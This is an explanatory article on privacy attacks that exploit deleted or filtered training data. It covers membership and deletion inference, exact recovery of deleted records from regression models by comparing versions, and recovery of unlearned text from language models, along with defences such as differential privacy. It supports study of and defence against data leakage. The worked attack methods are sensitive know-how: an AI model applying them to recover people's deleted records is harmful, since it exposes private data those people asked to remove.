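# Attacks that exploit gaps in a machine-learning training set

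## What a gap in training data is, and how it can leak information

A gap in training data is missing data that one would expect a machine-learning model to have learned from. Someone may have deleted it, a filter may have removed it, or nobody may ever have included it. Developers mostly create gaps to protect people, such as patients who withdraw consent, artists who do not want a model to copy their style, or members of the public, who are safer if chatbots know less about weapons. But an outsider can sometimes use the gap to infer what is missing, in which case the protective step itself leaks information.

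### Learning from examples

A model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training computes these numbers from a collection of examples, the training set. Google's introductory lesson *Linear regression* shows the process with a very small model, a straight line that predicts a car's fuel economy from how heavy it is. The line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, which both start near zero. The training program measures how far the line's predictions are from the cars' actual fuel economy (the loss), moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. After about 1,000 rounds the loss stops falling, with the slope at −5.44 and the intercept at 35.94.

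Those two numbers depend on every car in the table. Removing one car and fitting the line again usually gives a slightly different line. Removing a car unlike the others, such as a very heavy one with excellent mileage, may shift the line a good deal. Such a record is called an outlier, and its absence is the easiest to notice.

Chatbots and image generators have vastly more parameters and learn from billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but they learn through the same loop of error and adjustment. One record among billions usually changes such a model very little, unless the model has partly memorised it. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, according to MIT's 2023 lecture *Data Privacy and Security*, and an outsider can measure that confidence.

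### How data goes missing

A record can go missing after training, for example when a customer asks a bank to delete it and the bank has to take it out of a model that has already learned from it. Researchers call this unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, while methods that need less computation adjust the existing parameters to approximate that result. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which aims to eliminate the record's influence on the parameters, from suppression, which only keeps the information out of the model's answers. Either way, the model has one version from before the deletion and one from after, and an attacker may hold a copy of each or only some saved answers from each. A version saved or released at one moment is called a snapshot.

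A filter, by contrast, can remove material before training starts. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the usual reasons for doing so, which are to reduce harmful content, drop duplicates, limit copyright and privacy violations, and keep out dangerous knowledge. No earlier model was trained on the material, so an attacker may have nothing to compare the finished model with. But a filter follows a rule, and anyone who can guess the rule can test it. A filter that removes near-duplicates (records so similar that it treats them as copies) also makes the inclusion of one person's record depend on someone else's. Other filters block certain answers from a finished model, which leaves a gap in the output instead of the training set. A leak through a component around the model, such as a filter, is called a side channel.

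Some people and categories were never in the data at all, such as an artist who opted out before collection began or the patients of a hospital that did not take part. The model holds no trace of their records, but other information may still point to them. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) note in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, that an explicit opt-out can itself do harm because it calls attention to the people who chose it.

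### What an attacker can gain

The least an attacker can learn is whether a particular record was in the training set. Working this out is called membership inference, and for some datasets it is enough to reveal private information. In the MIT lecture's example, a model has trained only on patients with HIV, so anyone who can place a person in its training set learns the person's HIV status. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a simple and common method in which the attacker checks the model's loss on the record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is lower than the average for training examples. Where a deletion has taken place, the attacker tries to find out whether the record was there before and whether it is absent now. If both are true, the attacker learns that the person was a patient and that somebody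 removed the record.

Reconstruction goes much further and recovers the content of the record itself. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an attacker who knows every training record except one and can read the model's parameters. Against logistic regression and similar simple models, this attacker can calculate the missing record exactly by solving a system of equations. Against neural networks that classify small images, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the parameters, and many of its reconstructions were close to the originals. They acknowledge that an attacker with this much knowledge is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that works against the strongest attacker also works against weaker ones. However, a more ordinary attacker can get into a similar position by comparing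 snapshots of a model from before and after a record is deleted.

An attacker may also produce an equivalent of the missing item from other data. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a woman who knows that her friend, a teacher with five years' experience, is about to start work in a new school district. When a newspaper prints the district's average salary for teachers with that experience, she learns roughly what he will earn, although none of the published data came from him. Nothing leaked through a gap, because the information was available elsewhere, and protecting the friend's own record would not have hidden it. Such a result is easy to mistake for a recovery of deleted data, and telling the two apart requires knowing what other information the attacker or the model had.

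### A leak by subtraction

The basic logic fits in one sum. A small firm announces that the average salary of its five employees is 52,000. One person leaves, and the firm announces that the remaining four earn 50,000 on average. The person who left therefore earned

5 × 52,000 − 4 × 50,000 = 260,000 − 200,000 = 60,000.

The firm never published an individual salary, but the attacker could work one out from the two averages and the number of staff at each date, knowing who had left.

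Denning warned in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) that comparing the mean salaries of two groups that differ by one person's record may reveal that person's salary. Large groups are vulnerable too. Nissim and colleagues imagine two professors at one university. In March, one writes that 202 of the 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, the other writes that the figure is 201 of 3,004. Each article is harmless by itself, but a student who reads both and finds out who dropped out in between learns something about the income of the dropout's family.

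Rounding the averages makes the leaver's salary harder to work out, especially in a large firm. If the firm with five employees had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, the calculated salary could be wrong by up to 4,500 either way, which still gives a fair idea of the real one. For a firm of 1,000 people, the same rounding could make the result wrong by about a million, so the calculation would be useless. Outliers weaken this protection. If the leaver had earned 500,000, the average for the five would have fallen from 140,000 to 50,000, and everyone in the office could have seen without any arithmetic that the leaver was very highly paid.

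An attacker can make the same comparison with a machine-learning model, using its answers instead of averages. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested this on five real-world datasets. The attack ran the same record through the models from before and after the deletion, and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the possible answers. A large enough difference suggested that the record was the deleted one. In several cases this worked better than membership inference on the original model alone, especially where that model generalised well and so revealed little on its own. In those cases, deleting the record exposed the person more than keeping it would have.

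People who request deletion of their data can also be attackers. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) observes that they can typically use the model both before and after the deletion, and that access to both versions helps them infer which other people's records the model still relies on.

### What the attacker can see and change

An attacker with black-box access can only query a model and read its replies, as any customer of an online service can. An attacker with white-box access can also read the model's parameters, for example because a hospital has put its risk-prediction model online for others to download. NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls the many cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the ordinary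 interface. Researchers usually use white-box attacks to find out how much an attacker could do in the worst case.

Some attackers can also alter the training set. In poisoning, they insert chosen examples, usually to make a model misbehave, though NIST cites experiments in which planted examples made it easier to infer facts about the rest of the data. Attackers can also create gaps on purpose. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that leaves out selected examples to make a model misclassify one chosen target, with a success rate above 80 per cent in the white-box setting. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2026), Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues distorted the conclusions of statistical models by hiding fewer than 20 per cent of the entries in a table. These two attacks create gaps to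 make a model err, whereas the cases that follow concern disclosure.

### Differential privacy

Since exact figures make the subtraction possible, the obvious remedy is to blur them, and the difficulty is knowing how much blur is enough. Differential privacy supplies a standard. Let A be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a result, which may be a published average or an entire trained model. Let D and D' be two datasets that differ in at most one record, such as the staff list with the leaver and without. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

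P[A(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(D') in S] + δ.

Differential privacy requires any result to be nearly as likely without a person's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two likelihoods must be. At ε = 0.1, a result can be about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it; at ε = 1, about 2.7 times. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which NIST interprets as the probability that information leaks by accident. If both are zero, the result cannot depend on anyone's record, so it is useless as a statistic.

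The firm's exact averages fail this test. The published figure is certain to be 52,000 if the leaver is on the list, and it is never 52,000 otherwise. If S contains only that figure, the condition becomes 1 ≤ exp(ε) · 0 + δ, which is false for any ε and any δ below 1.

Suppose the firm instead adds a random amount to each average and publishes 53,500 and 49,000. The attacker's calculation now gives 71,500, and the attacker cannot tell how far off that is. The amount of noise a figure needs depends on how much one person could change it. O'Reilly's *Welcome to Differential Privacy*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a class of ten with exam marks from 0 to 100, where changing one mark can shift the average by at most 10 points. In a class of 1,000, it could shift the average by at most 0.1 points, so hiding one person in a large group takes far less noise. The noise must be enough to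 hide even the most extreme mark anyone might get, so the method protects outliers too.

The formula also limits membership inference directly. If δ is zero and ε is 1, an attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a certain record was in the data can't become more than about 73 per cent sure from any result. Each further release weakens the protection. Two snapshots with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit to about 88 per cent, still well short of the certainty that the two salary averages gave.

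Noise reduces accuracy, so organisations often settle for a large ε. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61. At that value, a result may be over 300 million times as likely with a record as without it, so the worst-case bound alone rules out almost nothing. The real protection may be much better, but NIST says that it is difficult to estimate and recommends that developers also attack their own systems to measure the leakage. Balle and colleagues found that an ε too large to stop membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction. NIST reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards has made vendors' promises hard to judge.

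Differential privacy compares the results of using data with and without one person's record, so it cannot stop anyone from estimating a teacher's pay from other teachers' pay. Its guarantee also covers only the procedure that has been proved private. If a filter compares records with one another before training, the system can still leak information even if the training run is differentially private.

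## Deleted records recovered from simple models

The EU's GDPR and California's CCPA give people the right to have a company delete their data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, the most thorough way to comply is to retrain it without that person's record. Anyone who has both the old and new models can then compare them in the same way as the two salary averages. Careful deletion does not prevent this, because if the company changes nothing else, the deleted record accounts for the entire difference between the models, apart from any randomness in training.

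Old versions of a model are often easy to obtain. *TRACE* (2026) notes that providers keep them to undo a faulty update, audit or debug the system, or release a new version in stages. Providers cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, and customers of an online service may have saved its earlier answers.

### Finding out which record has gone

The attacker in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* first builds practice models to learn which differences between two models' answers indicate a deletion. The researchers trained 20 of these models, deleted 100 records from each, one at a time, and retrained after every deletion. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the change in answers about a deleted record from the change in answers about a record that was never in the data. The practice data doesn't have to match the target's closely. Against decision trees, a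 classifier trained on Instagram data from New York did almost as well on a model trained on Los Angeles data as on one trained on New York data.

The researchers scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above one that was never in the training set. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| Training data | Model | AUC with the original model only | AUC with both models |
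|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Accident | Decision tree | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Instagram, New York | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | DenseNet, a deep neural network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The original decision trees and logistic regression revealed almost nothing on their own, but the second model made the deleted record easy to spot. The researchers suspect that trees are so vulnerable because removing one record can change a tree's structure. The small digit-reading network hardly changed when it lost an image, and the second model barely helped the attacker.

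*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) defines an attacker's success through a game. In deletion inference, a challenger picks two records at random from a training set and shows them to the attacker, who may also query the trained model. The challenger then tosses a coin to decide which of the two records to delete, retrains the model without it, and lets the attacker query the new model. The attacker wins by identifying the deleted record. Guessing wins half the time, so a system is insecure to the extent that some attacker can do better. The attacker knows that a record has been deleted, and the game tests only whether the attacker can tell which one.

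Gao and colleagues' attack on this game needs no practice models. A model usually fits its training records better than other records, so its loss on a record should rise after that record is deleted. The attacker measures the rise for both candidates and guesses that the one with the larger rise was deleted. Gao and colleagues proved that if training finds the lowest possible average loss, deleting a record can never lower the loss on that record or raise the average loss on the remaining records. An attacker who does not know the correct answers can instead pick the candidate whose prediction changed more.

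Over 1,000 rounds against linear regression, the attack correctly identified which of two candidate records had been deleted 99.8 per cent of the time, both on a table of 506 Boston house prices and on one of 442 diabetes patients. Without the correct answers, it still succeeded over 99 per cent of the time. It was always right against a decision tree. Its success rate was between 69 and 88 per cent against logistic regression, depending on the dataset, and between 54 and 93 per cent against small neural networks. Most of these datasets have only a few hundred records, so each record has a large effect on the model, and choosing between two candidates is much easier than picking one person out of a population. But the method also identified the deleted image in most pairs when the researchers removed 100 images at once from neural networks trained on 15,000 or more.

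### Recovering content through queries

Deletion reconstruction is harder than deletion inference because the challenger shows the attacker no candidates. The attacker queries the model before and after the deletion and must then produce the record, or something within a set distance of it. Anyone who can do this reliably can also win the deletion inference game by naming the candidate closer to the reconstruction, provided the two candidates are not too alike.

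Gao and colleagues first attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. After a stored image is deleted, new images that were most similar to it take the label of the next most similar stored image, which is sometimes different. The attacker runs a collection of images through both versions of the classifier, keeps those whose label changed, and reconstructs the deleted image by taking a vote among them at each pixel. On handwritten symbols labelled by language, the attack recovered 40 out of 100 deleted symbols, and the classifier gave 35 of the 40 reconstructions the correct language. When the researchers used the same voting method on a single model, with no second version to compare, the classifier labelled only one reconstruction correctly.

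Recovering only the deleted record's label is easier. If a model gives a certain label less often after the deletion, the deleted record probably had that label. With logistic regression, this guess was right for 93 per cent of deleted iris flowers, 97 per cent of wines and 87 per cent of breast tumours. For models that predict a number, Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows everything about the deleted person except the outcome. Deleting the record moves the model's prediction for that person away from the true value, so the attacker starts from the old prediction and adjusts it in the opposite direction. This cut the error by about 70 per cent on both house prices and diabetes, compared with the better of the old and new models' predictions.

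### Solving for the deleted record

Deleting a person's record from a linear regression model can expose that record, although these models were considered safe because they have few parameters and little room to memorise anyone. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested linear models trained on American income data. A leading membership inference attack on a single model did little better than guessing. But an attacker given the parameters from before and after a deletion could recover the deleted person's data almost perfectly.

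The attacker has white-box access to the models from before and after the deletion and some public records from the same kind of population, but has none of the training data and knows nothing about the deleted record. The model's owner retrains completely after each deletion, so the attack does not rely on flawed unlearning.

The attack follows from the equation that defines linear regression. Let X be a table with one row for each person and one column for each feature, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Let y be the list of outcomes, such as incomes, and θ the parameters. Least-squares fitting chooses the θ that satisfies Cθ = Xᵀy, where C = XᵀX is a small square table that records how the features vary together. Deleting a person with features x and outcome y₀ subtracts xxᵀ from C and xy₀ from Xᵀy. The two models therefore satisfy

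C θ_before = Xᵀy

(C − xxᵀ) θ_after = Xᵀy − xy₀.

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one and rearranging gives

C (θ_before − θ_after) = x (y₀ − xᵀθ_after).

The bracket on the right is the residual, a single number equal to the deleted person's true outcome minus the new model's prediction. If the attacker multiplies the change in parameters by C, the result is the deleted person's record scaled by the residual. Because of the column of ones, the intercept entry is the residual itself. Dividing the other entries by the residual gives the features, and adding it to the new model's prediction gives the outcome.

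When the intercept is the only feature, this is the salary calculation. C is the number of staff, and the leaver earned 5 × (52,000 − 50,000) = 10,000 more than the new average.

An example with one feature shows the whole procedure. Fit a line to the points (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5) and (5, 17). The four values of the feature add up to 8 and their squares to 30, so C has the rows (4, 8) and (8, 30). The fitted line has an intercept of −1/14 and a slope of 23/7. Now delete the last point. The other three lie exactly on a line with intercept 1 and slope 2, so the change in parameters, before minus after, is (−15/14, 9/7). Multiplying by C gives

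4 × (−15/14) + 8 × 9/7 = 6

8 × (−15/14) + 30 × 9/7 = 30.

The deleted record's feature is 30/6 = 5. The new line predicts 1 + 2 × 5 = 11 at that point, and adding the residual of 6 gives the label, 17, so the attacker has recovered (5, 17) exactly.

Many owners use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large parameters. The equation stays exact if C includes the penalty and λ does not change. The paper's derivation has an extra divisor in the multiplier that is correct only if C leaves out the deleted row. This does not affect the result, because dividing by the intercept's entry cancels the multiplier.

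The attack fails if the deleted point lies exactly on the new line, because the residual is then zero and the parameters do not change. The attacker learns only that the point was on the line. An outlier usually has a large residual, so deleting it changes the parameters a lot. An attacker without white-box access can still work out a linear regression's parameters by querying it, if the answers are precise. This takes two queries for a line and d + 1 for a model with d features.

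The equation also explains the 70 per cent improvement. In the example, the old model predicts about 16.4 for the deleted point and the new one predicts 11. The true value, 17, lies beyond the old prediction by 0.12 times the gap between the two. A typical record in a larger dataset barely changes the model, so the attacker has to use a much larger multiple of the gap. Gao and colleagues got their best results with multipliers of 17.5 for house prices and 30 for diabetes. The right multiplier differs from record to record, so using the same one for all of them leaves some error.

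### When the attacker has to estimate C

An outsider rarely knows C, because computing it requires the private records. Bertran and colleagues replace it with Ĉ, the same table calculated from public records, and set the unknown penalty to zero. This makes the recovered features approximate. Suppose the attacker in the example has only four public points, with feature values of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Ĉ then has the rows (4, 7) and (7, 21), and multiplying Ĉ by the change in parameters gives about 4.7 and 19.5. The attacker would conclude that the deleted point was roughly (4.1, 14.0), when it was (5, 17).

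Four points give a poor estimate, but the error shrinks as the public sample grows, provided it comes from the same population. A difference in size between the public and private samples changes the scale of the residual but not of the features, because the division cancels any overall scaling in the features. With twice as many public records as private ones, the residual is about twice as large as it should be. An attacker who also wants the outcome therefore needs to know roughly how many records the model trained on.

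The researchers tested the attack on income data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They split the data into a private and a public part, deleted each private record in turn, retrained the model, and compared the reconstructed record with the real one. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. As baselines, they used the average public record and the public record whose prediction changed most after the deletion. The attack was nearly perfect in all three states and far more accurate than either baseline. It worked even though the models predicted incomes poorly, accounting for only 28 to 31 per cent of the variation.

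*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public data. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data. In the system studied, each participant sends the server its contribution to C and to Xᵀy, and the server sends back the updated model after every change. A malicious participant can submit its own changes and work out C (with the penalty included) from enough varied responses. Doing this before and after a deletion and subtracting the results gives the deleted record's contribution. With 512 features and ten classes, 52 responses on each side of the deletion are enough. All 2,220 simulated attacks with high-precision responses found the hidden table, and all 200 attacks on single images recovered the correct label. The attacker can also undo the deletion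 by sending the recovered contribution back to the server. The attack needs a period in which nobody else changes the model, and a server that does not check whose data it is receiving.

### Embeddings and other kinds of model

Many companies take a large model trained by someone else, leave it unchanged, and train only a simple final layer on their own data. The large model turns each input into an embedding, and the final layer works like a linear model on the embeddings. Bertran and colleagues recover the deleted record's embedding as before, then search for an input whose embedding matches it. The attacker must know how the embeddings are made, and that method must stay the same after the deletion. When Bertran and colleagues tested this with a fixed random transformation of the data into 4,096 features, the reconstructions of income records were again almost perfect.

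Logistic regression and most other models have no exact equation to solve, so the attack uses an approximation called Newton's method. When training is complete, the slopes of the loss over all the records, known as gradients, add up to zero. After one record is deleted, the sum is off by exactly that record's gradient. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the parameters move to bring the sum back to zero. An attacker can reverse this by multiplying the change in parameters by the curvature, estimated from public data, to get approximately the gradient of the deleted record. In a linear classifier, this gradient is the record times a number, so the attacker can read off the features much as before. If there are several classes, the sign of the gradient for each class's intercept also shows which class the record belonged to.

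The approximation makes the attack somewhat less accurate. On a yes-or-no version of the income question, its reconstructions were imperfect but better than both guesses, for logistic regression and for a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier. When the support vector machine used the 4,096 random features, the attack did about as well as picking the public record whose prediction changed most. The attack also beat the guesses on three collections of small images (MNIST digits, photographs of clothing and CIFAR-10), and many reconstructions looked very similar to the originals. Some of these models were weak, and the simplest one for CIFAR-10 labelled only 39.5 per cent of new images correctly.

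Other attacks target deeper networks. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) tests attempts to reconstruct deleted chest X-rays, faces and photographs. An attack that compared the models from before and after the deletion had an average squared error of 0.064 on the X-rays, against 0.208 for a basic attack without the later model. *ReTrace* (2026) trains a generator by reinforcement learning, using the traces that a deletion leaves in the model as the reward. It recovered up to 73.1 per cent of individual deleted samples from deep networks, and outperformed Bertran and colleagues' attack on measures of similarity to the deleted data. The largest network tested was DistilBERT, which is very small next to a current chatbot. In federated learning, unlearning often takes several rounds, which dilutes the deleted data's effect on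 the model. *DRAUN* (2025) nevertheless describes how a malicious server can reconstruct the data without knowing which unlearning method the participant used.

### Hiding one deletion among others

An attacker who has access to the model only after the deletion cannot compare it with the earlier version. If the owner has retrained from scratch, the new model holds no trace of the deleted record. Owners can therefore protect people by not publishing earlier versions, but this does not help when outsiders already have copies of those versions or answers from them.

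Owners can also process several deletions at once. The change in parameters multiplied by C then equals the sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by its residual. Suppose the example had a fifth point, (3, 10), and the owner deleted it together with (5, 17). The new line still has intercept 1 and slope 2, and the residuals are 3 and 6. The attacker's calculation gives (9, 39), which looks like a single point at about (4.3, 18.7), though no such point existed. But a batch protects an outlier much less. If one residual is 600 and the other is 3, the sum is very nearly a multiple of the record with the larger residual.

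*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* reports that deleting records in batches only partly protects them. Against logistic regression on the New York data, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 for a batch of 0.2 per cent of the records. The researchers doubt that many batches in practice would be larger than that. Batching also keeps people's data in the model until enough others request deletion. Splitting the training data into parts, training a small model on each and averaging their answers also weakened the attack, because each record then affects only one of the small models.

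Owners can also give out less information. Showing only the model's top one, two or three probabilities barely hindered the attack. Showing only the predicted label reduced it to near guessing, since deleting one record seldom changes a label. However, the researchers warn that attackers can recover much of the missing detail by asking many slightly different questions. Owners can also round the server's responses. When Quan and Montana rounded them to single precision, about seven significant digits, none of 10,000 test predictions changed. An attacker who used only ordinary examples then recovered the correct label for 9.8 per cent of deleted digits, which is no better than guessing, and for 36.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, down from 100 per cent for both. An attacker who sent artificial data still recovered 92 out of 100 digits and all 100 photographs, though the server could easily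 detect such data by their size.

### Differential privacy and the people who stay

Differential privacy worked well in the experiments from *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. Against logistic regression, training with ε = 4.64 cut the attack's AUC from about 0.97 to 0.52 or less, and ε = 0.7 brought it to about 0.5. But Gao and colleagues note that private training usually makes a model much less useful than ordinary training on the same amount of data. Most unlearning methods also aim only to match what retraining would have produced, and the regression attack exploits retraining itself. Bertran and colleagues point to stricter definitions that rule such attacks out, for example by placing conditions like differential privacy on the whole sequence of released models.

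The privacy guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of models because the people who stay are in the training data for every version. If an owner trains each version from scratch with fresh noise, the contents of a deleted record affect only the versions from before the deletion. Someone who stays through ten separate deletions is in the training data for eleven models, so to keep the combined privacy loss ε fixed, the owner has to add more noise to each model or retrain less often.

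Deleting one person's record can reveal private information about people who remain in the dataset. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose a firm publishes the median salary of five people who earn 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, which is 50,000. The highest earner asks the firm to delete her record, and the firm publishes the median again. For an even number of people, the paper uses the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is 40,000, the exact salary of someone who did not ask for a deletion.

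Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task in which deletions provably reveal nearly the whole dataset to an attacker. The number of marker records determines which questions about the other records the owner must answer. Without deletions, the owner can answer with differential privacy. But an attacker who owns the markers and deletes them one at a time forces the owner to answer every question, and the combined answers expose the data. The attacker needs very few markers. The task is artificial, and in ordinary classifiers the effect on the remaining records seems to be much smaller. In the experiments on the New York data, the attack's AUC for those records was below 0.6.

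The owner of a dataset can publish a simple total once, with noise, and after each deletion subtract the deleted person's exact value from the published figure. The noise protects everyone still in the data, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. But anyone who compares the totals before and after a deletion learns the deleted person's exact value. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think people should be free to have their data deleted even at some risk to themselves, as long as they know about the risk.

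## Text recovered after a language model was retrained without it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Deleting a passage from the training set and retraining the model changes these probabilities, usually most for the words in the passage. An attacker who can compare the probabilities from before and after retraining can sometimes recover the deleted passage.

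### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers regarded exact unlearning as the strongest form of deletion because a retrained model holds no trace of the deleted text. Querying it should therefore reveal nothing about that text except words anyone could have guessed and facts the remaining text supplies.

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model for every deletion request, so most use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer and pushes the model away from its earlier predictions. RMU steers the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic towards a random pattern. Developers often add a second objective to keep performance on other text steady.

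Unlearning methods do not guarantee that the information has gone. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that simple linear tests could still detect information about the forgotten data in a model's internal activations after unlearning had apparently succeeded. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested unlearned models against a control model that had never learned the facts, and the unlearned models relearned them much faster than the control learned them. A model retrained without the facts passes this test automatically because it is the control.

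### How two versions point to the missing text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (also titled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*) that exact unlearning can help an attacker recover the deleted text. The attacker has the logits of the models from before and after unlearning, either from downloaded copies or from an online service that reveals them. The attacker also knows how the deleted passage begins, which in most tests meant the first half of a sentence, and has to produce the rest.

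The attack treats the earlier model's predictions as a blend of the later model's predictions and those of an imaginary model that has learned only the deleted text. The step from the later model to the earlier one therefore points towards the deleted text, and the attacker goes further in the same direction. For each possible next token, the estimate is

log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after),

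where p_before and p_after are the two models' probabilities for the token, and q is its estimated probability in the deleted text, up to a scaling factor. With w = 1 the formula just gives back the earlier model, so the attacker uses a larger value. The attacker takes the token with the highest estimate, adds it to the passage and moves on to the next.

Suppose a deleted medical note reads "the tumour was malignant", and the attacker has everything but the last word. The earlier model gives "benign" a probability of 0.4 and "malignant" 0.3, so its most likely completion is wrong. The later model gives "benign" 0.4 and "malignant" 0.1. With w = 2, the estimate is proportional to p_before² / p_after, which is 0.4 for "benign" and 0.9 for "malignant". The attacker recovers the right word because the deletion lowered the probability of "malignant" and did not change that of "benign".

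Grammar, medical vocabulary and the notes that stayed in the training set affect the original and retrained models in much the same way, so comparing the two largely cancels these influences and leaves mostly the effect of the deleted text. The regression attack relies on the same cancellation, but with a language model the attacker has no equation that yields the record exactly and gets only a better guess at each word.

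The comparison can also go badly wrong with very improbable words. If the earlier model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a million and the later model gives it one in a trillion, the token's estimate is 1, which is higher than the estimate for "malignant". Wu and colleagues therefore discard any token that the earlier model rates as far less likely than its first choice. The correct word should have at least a modest probability under the earlier model, because that model trained on the passage.

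### How much text came back

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, which are small by current standards. They fine-tuned each on one of three collections: BBC news articles, biographies of invented authors, or passages from biology papers. To simulate exact unlearning, they fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the same collection without a random 10 per cent. The table gives the percentage of deleted passages whose missing part the attack recovered in full, using only the retrained model, only the original fine-tuned model, or both.

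| Text | Model | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News | Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented biographies | Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

An attacker can recover almost none of the deleted text from the retrained model alone, as advocates of retraining expect. Much of the exposure comes from the earlier model, which anyone with a copy could have attacked even without a deletion. Having both models increases the exposure, sometimes a lot. For a news passage in Phi-1.5, deletion cuts the chance of full recovery from about 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent if the attacker has only the current version, but raises it to 22 per cent if the attacker also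 kept the old one.

The gain was largest when the earlier model had memorised the text moderately well. With more rounds of training, the earlier model could reproduce more of the text on its own, and the comparison added less. The size of the deletion made little difference. The attack also worked on Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model, where recovery of the invented biographies rose from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent.

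In another test, the attacker knew only a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 1,000 fictional medical records in the format of doctors' visit notes, then deleted 100 of them. The later model alone reproduced none of the deleted records exactly, the earlier model alone reproduced 14 per cent, and the two together reproduced 21 per cent. Even without the later model, the earlier one reproduced most of a record describing a patient's request for HIV-prevention drugs. The researchers trained the model on these records for 11 passes, compared with two or three for the other collections, so it was unusually likely to memorise them.

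All these experiments repeat only the fine-tuning, and both versions start from the same pretrained parameters. A passage that appears once in the trillions of words used for pretraining would probably be much harder to recover. The earlier model might never have memorised it, and two complete training runs would also differ by chance.

### When the attacker does not know how the text begins

*TRACE* describes an attack on approximate unlearning that requires only the model's parameters from before and after unlearning, and none of the deleted text. Approximate unlearning often changes embeddings only for the tokens it processes, so an attacker can compare the two embedding tables to get an approximate list of the words in the deleted text. The attack then builds sentences from this list, favoring those that are likely under the earlier model and much less likely under the later one. It keeps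 many different openings at first to avoid reconstructing the same sentence repeatedly.

When eight news sentences at a time were deleted from Llama2-7B, the attack recovered more than 92 per cent of them word for word under each of six approximate methods. The same search using only the earlier model recovered between 14 and 38 per cent. With 128 sentences deleted at once, the attack recovered about 74 per cent. On the smaller TinyLlama model, it recovered 51 per cent of the sentences after NPO, an approximate method, and 5 per cent after exact retraining.

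Wu and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested their own attack on several approximate methods. It recovered 12.0 per cent of the invented biographies after exact retraining, but only 7.3 to 9.0 per cent after approximate unlearning, close to the 7.0 per cent recovered from the earlier model alone. The approximate methods had damaged the model, and its answers about the retained biographies were much worse than after retraining, in most cases less than half as close to the correct text. The differences between the earlier and later models therefore reflected this damage as well as the deletion. *TRACE* used whichever unlearned version behaved most like a retrained model, so the differences it measured would have reflected the deletion more clearly. The two attackers also start with different knowledge, so the results do not show that either kind of deletion is safer in every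 case.

### Signs of unlearning in a model's answers

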